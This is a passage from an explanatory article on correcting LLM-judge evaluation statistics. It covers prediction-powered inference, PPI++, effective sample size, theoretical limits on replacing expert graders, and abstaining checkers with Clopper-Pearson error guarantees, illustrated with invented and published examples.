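With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 the judge's verdicts are not used. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. In the example it is about 0.53, which gives 15% − 0.53 × 1.5% = 14.2%. The table compares the methods on the same invented data, with approximate 95% margins of error.

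| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20.0% | ± 1.8 points |
| Experts alone | 15.0% | ± 4.9 points |
| Correction formula | 13.0% | ± 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 13.5% | ± 4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 14.2% | ± 3.8 points |

The judge alone has the smallest margin of error and the worst estimate, because its margin accounts only for the random choice of claims, not for the judge's mistakes. The correction formula does worse here than using the 200 expert grades alone. This also happens with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

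In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. Their proof requires the experts' items to be a random draw from the same population as the judge's. Otherwise, the formula may be the better choice. Suppose the expert labels come from a planted-error test in which half the claims are wrong. The invented judge flags 2.5 points too few on that test, so prediction-powered inference would raise the estimated error rate from the judge's 20% to 22.5%, although the true rate is 13%. The correction formula would still give 13%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test as on natural claims.

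For a new evaluation, it is usually better to have experts grade a random sample of the answers under study and use PPI++. The estimates may still be inaccurate if the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### What to report

Researchers often show that a judge agrees well with experts and then analyse its raw scores as if experts had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a real example in which this produces a false finding. A panel of six models scored 860 student essays on four topics and agreed fairly well with human raters (weighted Cohen's kappa = 0.66). The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47).

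On a scale from 1 to 5, the panel had scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on average and essays on another 0.06 points too low. An overall agreement score can't reveal this kind of error. Applying prediction-powered inference with 30 human ratings per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of the human-rated essays, the corrected test produced false alarms 5% of the time, the intended rate.

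Arawjo recommends the following practice:

- Choose the items for expert grading at random, with at least 30 for each system or condition, and report no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.
- Develop the judge's prompt on separate data, because a judge adjusted to fit the expert sample will look more accurate than it is.
- Correct the scores however good the agreement looks.
- Publish the judge's exact version and prompt, the sampling method, the agreement with experts, the correction method, a confidence interval and the effective sample size.

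The effective sample size is the number of expert grades that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective sample size = expert grades ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − expert grades ÷ all items))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.44, so combining 200 expert grades with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 335 expert grades alone would. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

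Thirty grades are enough for the method to work, but the estimate is imprecise. With an error rate of 13%, a sample of 30 contains about four wrong claims, and even with the judge's grades added, the margin of error would be around 9 percentage points. A sample this small could show that a model is much worse than advertised, but couldn't distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%.

Fiedler also advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their own confidence intervals, and saying whether the same calibration labels were used for several models. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that rewording the prompt or switching the judge can reverse a ranking, and that standard confidence intervals don't account for this. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks while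 the effect of the prompt stays the same. Repeating the analysis with a few different prompts and judges would at least show how much the result changes.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the experts

If judges can grade thousands of answers almost for free, a handful of expert labels might seem sufficient. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that there is a strict limit to this. Their theorem applies when:

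- experts and judge both grade each answer as simply right or wrong
- the experts grade a random sample
- the estimation method is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true rate on average
- the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

Under these conditions, no method can cut the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

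The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased method can be more precise than optimally tuned prediction-powered inference, so each expert label is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. The second shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. In that case, each label is worth at most two.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes when grading them. The judge is most useful if it flags all 10 wrong answers and 10 sound ones. Only half of its flags are then right, its ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it instead missed five wrong answers and flagged five sound ones, each label would be worth only about 1.25.

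The limit can apply to faithfulness judges even though comparing a claim with a passage is usually easier than writing the answer. The condition compares the judge's rate of agreement with experts to the model's rate of supported claims, and good models can meet it easily. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 matched the doctors' majority verdict 88.0% of the time. If it kept that agreement on a newer model with 95% of its claims supported, the limit would apply. A judge therefore saves the least expert time on the best models. With the invented judge, each expert label is worth up to 2.3 labels when 40% of claims are wrong, but only 1.3 when 5% are.

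Dorner and colleagues usually measured savings below the limit. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. Adding the judge's grades made each label worth more than two labels alone only when the model being graded was Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than the judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, a label was never worth more than two. They also note that in earlier studies the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

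All these models are old now, but better judges alone won't remove the limit, because the models they grade have improved too. The limit depends on how many mistakes the judge makes compared with the model it grades. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from two to four. Having the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helped somewhat. When a large Llama model gave probabilities to grade a smaller Llama that was 5% less accurate, each expert label was worth slightly more than two labels without a judge.

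### Withholding a verdict

A checker can also make fewer mistakes by abstaining on items it is likely to get wrong. Rushdi and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried this on the Qur'an and hadith quotations that Mubarak and colleagues collected for IslamicEval. They combined seven sets of model outputs, some already public and some from their own runs with models from different families. The checker gives the majority label if the seven mostly agree and abstains otherwise.

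The researchers used labelled data to decide how much disagreement to allow. They split the data 60/40 for calibration and used the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the quotations that the checker does label. This method finds the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the number of errors observed. For example, if a checker labels 100 quotations and gets 6 wrong, the true error rate is below 11.5% with 95% confidence.

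Trying several thresholds and keeping the best would make this limit too low, since one of them may look good by luck. Rushdi and colleagues therefore used a union bound, dividing the allowed chance of failure among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, the limit for 6 errors in 100 rises from 11.5% to about 15%.

When the checker abstained on 44% of the quotations in the competition's development data, it was right on 94% of the rest. Out of 100 quotations, it would leave 44 for a specialist and mislabel three or four of the other 56. It beat the competition's leaderboard score when it abstained on only 14%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the leaderboard score came from different test data, whose labels aren't public.

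The guarantee limits the average error rate among the labelled quotations, not the chance of error in any particular one. It holds only if the calibration labels are right, the calibration quotations are independent of one another, and future quotations resemble them. Independence is doubtful if several quotations come from the same answer. The IslamicEval quotations came from six small models answering in Arabic, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a newer model or an English translation without new labels.

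The limit comes from the labelled data, so it doesn't require the seven models to be right whenever they agree. If agreement were a poor sign of correctness, the checker would have to abstain more often to meet the same limit. This could happen in medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied models that answer medical questions over several rounds until they reach a consensus, and found that their final agreement was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. How they reached agreement was more informative. Models that talk to one another can converge on a shared mistake, so Rushdi and colleagues' result may not carry over to such systems.

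The share of claims a checker can keep also depends on how strict the guarantee is. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) compared guarantees for systems that remove doubtful claims from an answer. Limiting the expected share of false claims to 10% kept 39.9% of the supported claims, while the paper's stricter guarantee for whole answers kept only 3.1%. That leaves too little for a useful answer, so the weaker guarantee is more practical for most uses. The weaker guarantee can also give some claims more weight than others, so that a false dose counts more toward the error limit than a wrong date.
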